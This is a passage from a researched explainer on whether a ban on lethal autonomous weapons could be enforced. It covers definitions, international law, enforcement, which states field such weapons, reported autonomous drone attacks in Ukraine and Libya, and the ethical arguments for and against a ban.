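# Can a ban on lethal autonomous weapons be enforced when several states already have them?

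## What an autonomous weapon is and what enforcing a ban involves

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets on its own. UN documents call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS, and campaigners call it a "killer robot". Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. No treaty yet prohibits them. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Several militaries already have autonomous weapons, or drones that a software change could make autonomous, so a ban would require those states to give up something they possess.

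### The steps of an attack

To attack from a distance, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as a target, and engage it, which means using force against it. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain" or the targeting cycle and often divide it more finely. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, lists finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging, followed by an assessment of the effects, in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), which also gives the standard account of why regulation is hard. Machines have done some of the early steps for years. For example, a drone that flies itself between satellite-navigation waypoints does part of the finding, and few people object. The dispute is about selecting and engaging, because when a machine does these steps, a program instead of a person decides to use force.

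People are involved at every step in using a remotely controlled weapon. The most common example today is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera and usually destroys in the attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026) describes the crew behind a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. In total, it takes three to six people for one drone to hit one target. The table sets out how autonomy removes most of that work.

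| Step | Remotely controlled weapon | Supervised autonomous weapon | Unsupervised autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator, through the camera | Software | Software |
| Identify | Operator | Software | Software |
| Select | Operator or commander | Software, while a human watches | Software |
| Engage | Human gives the order; software may steer the last stretch | Software, unless a human stops it | Software |
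| Last human decision | To attack this target | To let the attack run or stop it | To activate the weapon |

The usual shorthand for the three columns is human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" (or "off the loop"). DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes the first as direct human involvement in a process, the second as human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and the third as no human involvement at all. The middle term is the most problematic. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. A person watching one ship-defence gun can plausibly stop it, but someone watching a hundred drones with a few seconds to veto each attack probably cannot, although both systems are designed with a human on the loop.

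The most widely quoted official definition comes from the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. A separate category, "semi-autonomous", covers weapons meant to engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may track and prioritise targets, choose when to fire, and use terminal guidance, which is onboard software that steers it through the last stretch of its flight. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A decades-old gun that shoots down incoming missiles can therefore count as autonomous,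 while a drone that uses a lot of machine learning may not.

Even this definition leaves doubtful cases. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop means the decision to launch, which the pilot makes, or the final guidance, which the missile does itself. The Pentagon treats such homing munitions as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

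*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. Under the directive, a particular formation is a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" is too general. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the area to attack, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

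Bondar and Mande would widen the definition further to include software that assigns targets to many drones at once, because the lethal decision may occur in that software rather than in the drone. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The UN talks produced their own negotiated definition in September.

### Why one drone can be all three

A drone with a camera, a radio and a fast enough processor can recognise objects in the picture. Suppose its software marks a shape on the road as a probable tank. One version of the software then waits for the operator to press a key before the drone attacks. Another starts a ten-second countdown, and the drone attacks unless the operator cancels. With a third, the drone attacks at once and can do so with its radio switched off. The airframe, camera and explosive are the same in all three cases. *Verifying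 Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) is mainly about how to detect the use of lethal autonomy. In it, Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare at King's College London, writes that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on an otherwise remotely operated weapon.

Orders, like software, can determine whether a weapon is used autonomously. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security describes them as able to complete a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, buyers are using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and they could switch to autonomous use without buying anything new. The simplest FPV drones, however, have no processor that could recognise a target, so they would need new hardware first.

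The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a Cold War agreement that has since lapsed, relied on defining and counting tanks, artillery and aircraft. Sauer argues that this method fails for autonomous weapons, because almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions and nobody can tell from the outside how much it depends on a human. A rule about autonomous weapons has to govern how tasks are divided between people and machines, which inspectors can't determine by examining weapons in a depot and can observe, at best, while the weapons are in use.

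### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons because it covers all weapons, including those that no treaty mentions by name. Its main written sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. The duty of distinction obliges armed forces to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders must also take precautions, such as checking what a target is and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Applying these rules requires judgement. Sauer points out that IHL defines civilians only by what they are not, and that proportionality has no numerical scale, so someone has to weigh it case by case.

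A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a town where it cannot tell residents from soldiers already breaks international humanitarian law. A ban would go further and forbid certain attacks even when the weapon hits a lawful target. This could make violations harder to prove, because the only evidence might be a destroyed tank, which would look much like one destroyed by a weapon under human control.

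### How a treaty binds a state

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state usually consents by signing the treaty and then ratifying it under its own constitutional procedure. The CCW consists of a framework with separate protocols on particular weapons, and its members decide which protocols to accept. A member could therefore stay out of a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

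Customary international law can bind states that have not signed a treaty. It develops from general practice that states accept as law, and the basic rules of international humanitarian law are customary. But custom forms slowly, and a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming is generally not bound by it. Possessor states, those that already have autonomous weapons or could field them at once, would have strong reason to object to a ban.

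A state can also end its consent, because most arms treaties allow a party to withdraw after giving notice. Under the CCW the notice period is a year, and a party that is at war when the year runs out stays bound until the fighting ends. In 2019 the United States used a withdrawal clause to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had prohibited an entire class of American and Russian missiles. In 2021, Sauer listed that treaty among several arms control agreements that had collapsed or were eroding, and wrote of an "arms control winter".

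No world police force exists to deal with a state that stays in a treaty but violates it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force, but the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto such a decision. According to Sauer, all five attach great military value to weapon autonomy. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In practice, any penalty for a powerful violator comes from other governments that choose to impose one and accept the harm to their own interests.

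### A total ban or two tiers

Proposals differ over how much to forbid. A total ban would prohibit every fully autonomous weapon, and Human Rights Watch called on governments to adopt one pre-emptively in November 2012 (Stop Killer Robots, *Losing Humanity report*). The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. By the time it reviewed the Pentagon's new directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) was asking for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates".

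In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting IHL, proposed rules that show how two tiers might look. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or warships. A house where soldiers have taken up position would not qualify, although under IHL its use can make it a lawful target for other weapons.

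Sauer avoids the word "ban" and prefers a positive obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. He grants that the two may amount to the same thing, but the wording affects what a treaty requires. Under his standard, a frigate might be allowed to switch on an automatic missile defence for short periods in open sea, while a tank in a city would need a person to trigger every shell.

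A total ban sets a simpler rule, but read literally it would prohibit the missile defences that protect ships and their crews, and states that rely on them would probably refuse to join. A two-tier treaty would be easier for those states to accept, but it would leave lawful autonomous weapons in military stocks, so finding one would not prove a violation. An investigator would have to establish what the weapon attacked and under what limits.

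### Five links of enforcement

It helps to separate enforcement of a ban on autonomous weapons into five links, although the term is sometimes used to mean only inspection or only punishment. A ban can fail at any link, so anyone judging a proposal has to test each one.

1. A clear rule. The parties need to agree on whether a given act breaks it. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that, as Just Security notes, has no formal or agreed definition. A treaty built on similar words would give an accused state room to argue that it had complied.

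2. The participation of the states that matter. These are the possessor states and the main suppliers of the technology. A treaty among countries that have no such weapons and want none would be easy to keep and would change little on the battlefield.

3. Detection. Other parties must be able to discover that a forbidden attack took place. Kallenborn contrasts autonomous weapons with nuclear ones: enriching uranium takes large cascades of centrifuges, while autonomy resides mostly in software. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya, but a senior Turkish official denied that anyone had used it in that way.

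4. Attribution to a state. Proof that a drone attacked without an operator does not establish who sent it. Sauer notes that software costs almost nothing to copy and that thieves can take it through cyberattacks; he also lists Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis among the armed groups with drones. A government might blame one of them, or a disobedient unit, or a malfunction.

5. A response costly enough to deter. Sanctions, a loss of military aid or retaliation in kind must outweigh what the violator gained. For a state that fears losing a war, the gain may be very large.

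The probabilities of the last three links multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation has an even chance of coming to light, that investigators then have an even chance of tracing it to a government, and that other states then respond half the time. The violator faces a penalty in one case out of eight. If it weighs only the expected penalty against the gain, the penalty must exceed eight times the gain to deter it. Raising any one of the three probabilities to certainty would halve the penalty needed, to four times the gain.

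Governments do not always calculate like this, and a ban can influence their conduct without catching every violation. Kallenborn expects that investigating and punishing violations afterwards would not stop all use of autonomous weapons, but thinks it might deter the worst uses and encourage common standards. A treaty can also work through domestic law. The conventions on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines require their parties to back the prohibition with criminal penalties, which puts officers, engineers and arms exporters at legal risk even without foreign inspections. It is uncertain how much these effects would restrain an army that believes it needs the weapon. A reasonable standard for an enforceable ban would allow for some violations but require that large-scale use stay rare and that any state resorting to it expect consequences.

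## Which states have autonomous weapons and how the weapons work

Navies have owned autonomous weapons since the Cold War, and few people objected to them. The war in Ukraine has since led to cheap drones with target-recognition software. A treaty would have to deal with both kinds of weapon. Existing weapons fall into four classes, which differ in what they attack and who or what chooses the target.

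| Class | Who or what chooses the target | Examples (maker or country) | States that hold or make them include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence guns | Radar and a computer, while a crew watches | Phalanx (Raytheon, US), AK-630 (Russia), Type 730 (China), Gökdeniz (Aselsan, Turkey) | United States, Russia, China, Israel, Turkey |
| Loitering munitions that home on radars | A receiver that matches signals to a stored list | Harpy (Israel Aerospace Industries), ASN-301 (China) | Israel, China, India, South Korea, Turkey |
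| Drones with terminal guidance | A human, before software takes over the steering | Lupynis (The Fourth Law, Ukraine), Lancet (Zala, Russia), Hornet (Perennial Autonomy, US) | Ukraine, Russia, United States |
| Drones that search for a target | Software, along a route or in an area that a human sets | V2U and some Molniya drones (Russia), Kargu-2 (STM, Turkey), Altius (Anduril, US) | Russia, Turkey, United States, China; Ukraine in tests |

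### Defence guns and radar-seeking munitions

The Phalanx, which more than twenty navies use, is a six-barrelled gun that protects a ship against missiles. One radar searches the sky, and a computer works out which objects are flying fast towards the ship. A second radar then follows the target and the stream of bullets so the computer can correct the aim. The gun reaches about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in five seconds. The crew can't approve each burst in that time, so they decide instead when to switch on the automatic mode.

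These guns have fired on targets that no human selected, sometimes the wrong ones. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Persian Gulf, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips as a decoy. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that can wait over an area before it attacks. Its crew decides in advance where it will circle and which kinds of radar it will respond to. When a signal matches the stored list, the Harpy dives on the transmitter. Nobody looks at the target first, so the Harpy will attack a radar whether it is beside a hospital or in an empty field. It cannot mistake a bus for a tank, because it reacts only to radar signals.

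Israel sold the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others, and China now makes the very similar ASN-301. The United States worked on a comparable missile, Tacit Rainbow, but cancelled it in 1991. Israel's next model, the Harop, allows more human control than the Harpy, because it has a camera and a radio link that let an operator choose the target and call off the attack.

### Drones that follow a target and drones that look for one

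With terminal guidance, an operator still chooses what to hit. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* describes a Russian Lancet video in which the operator keeps a rocket launcher inside a large square on the screen. A green border appears with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair then stays on the launcher until the strike. The American Hornet drone comes from a company founded and financed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, the US Army often uses the Hornet in training, and the company agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine with drones.

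A target-searching drone needs less from its operator, who can tell it which way to fly and what to look for, such as the first warehouse on the way, without giving it a particular building. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio-warfare specialist who advises President Zelensky, explained this in an interview reported in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He named the V2U and newer versions of the Molniya, a simple fixed-wing attack drone, as Russian designs that work this way. *New Russian attack drone hunts targets without GPS or human control*, published by the Ukrainian government-run outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a Russian drone with over 100 gigabytes of stored visual data, which the outlet thinks could let the drone classify and select targets alone.

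The public evidence about other countries is mostly about what their products can do. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including for lethal strikes. The advertising doesn't prove that the function works or that any army has switched it on.

### How terminal guidance works

Dozens of Ukrainian military units use The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with an added guidance unit. In October 2026, reporters watched a test outside Kyiv in which the drone carried no explosive and the target was a worn-out car. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes most of the test sequence.

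1. Camera. A pilot flies the drone by radio and watches its video. The same pictures also go to a small computer on board.
2. Processor. The computer runs a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in this case hours of combat footage. It recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Such software can outdo the pilot's eyes: one user quoted by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, says that the AI sees a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the pilot may not see it at all.
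3. Target lock. The pilot selects one object and a red flash on the monitor confirms the lock. The software now has an image of that object to follow.
4. Loss of the radio link. The pilot lets go of the control stick. The drone needs no further commands, so it can carry on if a jammer or a hill cuts the signal.
5. Final approach. In each new picture the software finds the object again, measures how far it has moved from the centre and steers to bring it back. The Lupynis can do this for the last 500 metres.

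A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those 500 metres in 18 seconds. A car driving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 250 metres in that time, so the drone would miss if it flew to the car's last known position instead of tracking it. Tracking can fail if smoke or trees hide the car, or if the software switches to a similar car beside it. If the link is gone, the pilot cannot correct the mistake.

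The head of the company's test team told NPR that humans select the target. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the technology can be used to navigate, to fly towards a target or to choose one autonomously. The hard part of choosing a target autonomously is recognizing the right object reliably when no human has pointed it out first.

### Why jamming pushed both armies towards autonomy

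A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone's radio uses, and it is most effective close to the target, where the pilot has to steer precisely. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 500 metres from the tank, it is 9.5 kilometres from the pilot, or 19 times as far, so the noise it receives is about 360 times (19 squared) as strong as the commands. Real radios resist some jamming by hopping between frequencies, but the noise still gets stronger relative to the commands as the drone approaches.

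Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023. Ukraine wanted it because Russian jamming kept cutting its drones off from their operators before they reached their targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Terminal guidance solves this problem for the last few hundred metres.

Armies can also get around radio jamming without autonomy, by using drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them and receive a human operator's commands through it. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed Beskrestnov's assessment that adding a cable to a Molniya reduces its warhead and range, although it could still strike up to 20 kilometres away. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv also reported that Russian units still relied largely on radio-controlled FPV drones because they lacked operators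 trained to fly the fibre-optic ones.

Long-range drones usually have no pilot and navigate by satellite signals, which jammers can also block or falsify. A drone can instead navigate with a camera and stored pictures of the ground. Beskrestnov expects jamming to cover all of Russia sooner or later, and says Ukraine will then need this kind of navigation for its own deep strikes.

Jamming also gives armies a reason to go beyond terminal guidance, and the reason grows stronger as enemy jamming improves. A pilot can lock onto a target only while the video link works. If the software can lock on from one kilometre away but jammers cut the link at three, the pilot never gets to choose a target. A drone that selects its own target can still attack after the link is lost.

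### The evidence that drones have chosen their own targets

To show that a drone attacked autonomously, investigators have to establish that no operator was controlling it and that its software, rather than a preset coordinate, determined what it hit. Public reports often support only one of these two points.

The most famous reported use of autonomous weapons, in Libya in 2020, is also one of the least well supported. In March 2021, a UN panel reported that soldiers and convoys loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" as they retreated from Tripoli. The panel named the Kargu-2 along with other drones and loitering munitions, and said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link. But it did not show which weapon hit which target, or that any particular Kargu-2 was operating without human control at the time. Kallenborn notes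 that even Ismail Demir, the Turkish official who denied the allegation, acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. There is therefore good evidence that the capability exists, but no proof that it was used in Libya.

A Ukrainian claim is more specific but depends on one man's account. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line, cut their communications and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they would attack anything they found in a given area. No video showed what they attacked. According to Ars Technica's report on the interview, piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible but far from certain,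 because artillery or other drones on the front line could also have killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) considers it unlikely to do so. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story, but in its favour, he was describing something that his own government says it does not do.

There are more reports about Russia's V2U, but they disagree on when it began to select its own targets. An AI-generated entry in a public incident database, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), states that the drone can find and attack targets without any communication channel and had already hit groups of people, including at markets. But in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets independently.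 Beskrestnov says that Russia began to enable AI control in the V2U in 2026, and that Russian troops used V2Us under AI control against petrol stations in Kharkiv that May. If he is right, pilots may have directed some of the earlier attacks. The drone could probably select targets by 2026, but the evidence for any single V2U attack consists mainly of statements by Ukrainian officials and experts.

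The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which drew on Ukrainian specialists who had examined the wreckage. The Molniya drone that killed them was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The Molniya carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted and contained terrain images for navigation. The specialists said that its code showed which kinds of objects it was trained to recognise and attack.

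These findings address both requirements. The missing antenna indicates that nobody was steering the drone, and the camera and recognition code indicate that it did more than fly to a set coordinate. There is still reason for doubt, because the examiners were Ukrainian and the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although the newspaper's reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two others. The human role was also larger than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. According to the experts, an operator sends the drone to a chosen site, such as a petrol station, and its software then selects what to hit there, such as the propane tanks. Even so, this is the strongest public evidence that a drone has killed people after selecting its final target itself.

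Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Five days before the deaths, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported a statement by Beskrestnov that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian site without a pilot. Lenta.ru is a Russian outlet, but it was repeating a Ukrainian claim, so its article is not a Russian admission.

Ukraine's official position is that it fields no weapons able to select and engage targets without human involvement. When its security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, it said that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission, following planned routes to aircraft that humans had already chosen. In 2026, however, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes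 that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August. Fedorov's statement is hard to reconcile with the official position, but it is good evidence that the tests are taking place because it comes from the side conducting them.

### The position in late 2026

In a report carried by ABC News on 21 November 2026, the Associated Press cited activists who said that drones able to strike independently had been deployed "in some select instances" but not widely. Campaigners for a ban have little reason to understate the spread of these weapons, which makes their statement that deployment was limited more credible. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, similarly writes that both armies in the Ukraine war use semi-autonomous drones and that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones is plausible within a few years.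 Small Wars Journal describes a US practice in which AI helps detect, identify and rank targets while a human keeps the authority to attack.

Russia appears to be furthest along in actual use. According to *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that Russia was already using AI drones at scale, while Ukraine had prototypes but had not managed to mass-produce them. His term "AI drones" includes drones that only navigate and recognise objects on their own, so his statement is compatible with the activists' statement.

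The most recent attacks may mark a change. An analyst cited in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) says that Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours at the start of December. He believes Russia is using the city to calibrate its AI guidance. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically, to get around jamming. Beskrestnov told the newspaper that a jammed drone with the standard program keeps searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while one with another program strikes wherever it is.

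Only the first program makes the drone an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because the second does not identify or select targets. An observer on the ground would have difficulty telling which program a drone was running. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people. Published accounts do not establish whether software selected the roof as a target, a person did, or neither did.

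Other states could get the equipment without much difficulty. Kryzhanivska reports that the Russian guidance systems run on widely available parts, such as the Raspberry Pi 4 hobbyist computer or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. A country that already builds camera drones could add such a computer cheaply, and would then mainly need the software and enough combat footage to train it.

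## The arguments for and against prohibition

Adding autonomy to a drone is cheap and easy, which affects whether a ban would work but not whether it would be desirable. Governments often blur these two questions because calling a treaty unrealistic is more comfortable than admitting they want the weapons. Some arguments for a ban support prohibiting only weapons that attack people, while others support prohibiting any weapon that acts faster than its supervisors can follow.

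### Telling civilians from fighters

The most common objection to autonomous weapons is that they will kill the wrong people. Software recognises a target by its appearance, heat or movement, and any of these can be misleading. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* (2024) gives three examples: a civilian with a shovel can look like a fighter with a rifle, a farmer may carry a rifle for self-defence, and a surrendering soldier still looks like a soldier. Laura Nolan, a software engineer and member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that commanders who use such weapons have to foresee the effects of an attack they do not fully control.

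How many civilians an autonomous weapon kills depends on where an army uses it as well as on how often its software errs. Suppose the software classifies 95% of people correctly, fighters and civilians alike. In a town with 980 civilians and 20 fighters, it would mark 19 fighters and 49 civilians as targets, so almost three quarters of those targets would be civilians. On a stretch of front with 960 soldiers and 40 civilians, the same software would mark 912 soldiers and two civilians.

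Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that armies should limit where they use them and what they attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army soldier now at the Center for a New American Security, has written that such weapons might be acceptable with limits on area, time and targets. A drone that attacks only tanks, in a zone that civilians have left, avoids most of the risk to civilians.

Autonomous weapons can be deceived, and an enemy will try to make their software fail. Sauer points out that some reflective tape on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car, and that armies have far less training data than car makers. He also says the software industry can get ordinary code down to between 0.1 and 0.5 mistakes per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a weapon with five million lines would contain 500 to 2,500 mistakes. Programmers can correct those one by one, but they can't do that inside a neural network.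 The risk of failure is a strong argument against weapons that hunt people in towns, but a weak one against a gun that shoots down missiles at sea.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, contains the best-known version of the argument about responsibility. Sparrow held that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender, and asked who could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine would sometimes choose badly. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because no one can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they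 cause. Other writers call this problem the "responsibility gap".

One reply is that the commander answers for the decision to launch. Releasing an unpredictable weapon near civilians is reckless, much as firing artillery without checking the map is. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC welcomed this at a preparatory meeting that month, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026). Under this principle a human has to answer for the weapon's use, but a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander who trusted a well-tested weapon may have had no such intent. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March that real accountability is possible only if people keep meaningful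 control over the weapon.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban, answer that criminal trials are only one of several ways to enforce the laws of war. Under Additional Protocol I, for example, a state owes compensation for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty. Sparrow's gap therefore seems real in criminal law but narrower than he thought. It is widest for weapons whose behavior their users cannot predict. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit those weapons and weapons that target people.

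Requiring a person to approve each attack closes the gap only if that person really decides. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had listed about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected Hamas militants, and that Israeli operators checked most of them for only 20 seconds before approving an attack. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. If he is right, human approval does little to protect the target, though it gives a court someone to try. That weakens the case for a minimal approval rule, but campaigners can reply that it is a reason to adopt a stricter one.

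### Being killed by a machine's decision

Some opponents would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that taking a life may require a human being to deliberate first. If so, a machine's accuracy cannot make up for the missing deliberation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has similarly called the weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant".

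Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that killing someone because they match a target profile treats them as less than human. To attack people, an autonomous weapon needs such a profile, which is a set of data such as weight, heat or sound that stands for a kind of person. Profiles can also discriminate, either because someone programs them to use age, sex or race or because the training data have that effect. The State of Palestine complained at the September meeting that developers test such technologies mostly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, and then sell them abroad as "battle-tested".

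Critics of the dignity argument usually reply that war already kills people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who fires a shell at map coordinates knows nothing about the soldiers there, and it is hard to see why a drone's camera would make their deaths less dignified. Its defenders can answer that the gunner chose that place at that moment. But the officer who sends a searching drone also chooses an area and a time, so the difference seems to be one of degree. It is large for a drone that searches a district for hours and small for one that searches a single trench a minute after launch.

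Human Rights Watch cites the Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent because it prohibits mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The treaty supports a rule requiring human control, but it offers less support for the idea that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, because its supporters cared mainly about the civilians whom mines maim. Human Rights Watch also invokes the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that obliges states to respect the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

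### Speed and spread

Two automated forces may also start or widen a fight that neither government wants. Sauer compares the danger to "flash crashes" on stock exchanges, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can intervene. On a border, one side's drones might mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's drones would fire back within seconds. Rival armies have no common authority that can make both stop, as an exchange can by suspending trading.

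Sauer cites a war game run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which players switched their simulated forces to "full auto" to show resolve. In one case the forces responded violently to a situation nobody had anticipated, and the conflict escalated although no player had intended to use force. He also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Petrov relied partly on a gut feeling and on his low opinion of the warning system, neither of which an automatic system would have had.

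A single case in a war game shows only that such escalation is conceivable. Machines may sometimes make restraint easier, because a government that has lost a drone has no dead crew to avenge. In June 2019 President Trump called off a strike on Iran, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the downing of an uncrewed American aircraft. The danger is greatest where automated forces face each other at close range during a crisis. Governments could reduce it with hotlines and agreed limits on automatic modes, without giving up every autonomous weapon.

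The last major argument for a ban is that the weapons will reach armed groups. According to Sauer, twelve countries had carried out drone strikes by 2021, and 38 countries and several armed groups, including Islamic State, had armed drones. Universities and civilian technology companies do most of the work on autonomy, so he thinks any army is highly unlikely to keep a monopoly on the technology.

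A treaty could slow the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, though it cannot stop a group from attaching a hobbyist's computer to a drone and copying software onto it. States produce the best combat footage, the most reliable recognition software and the largest number of drones, all of which reach others through sales, capture and theft. Human Rights Watch notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals only as weapons, because many of them have peaceful uses. A treaty on autonomy could likewise permit civilian image recognition, although a program that recognises trucks needs less adaptation for use in a weapon than most industrial chemicals do.

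### Whether existing law is enough

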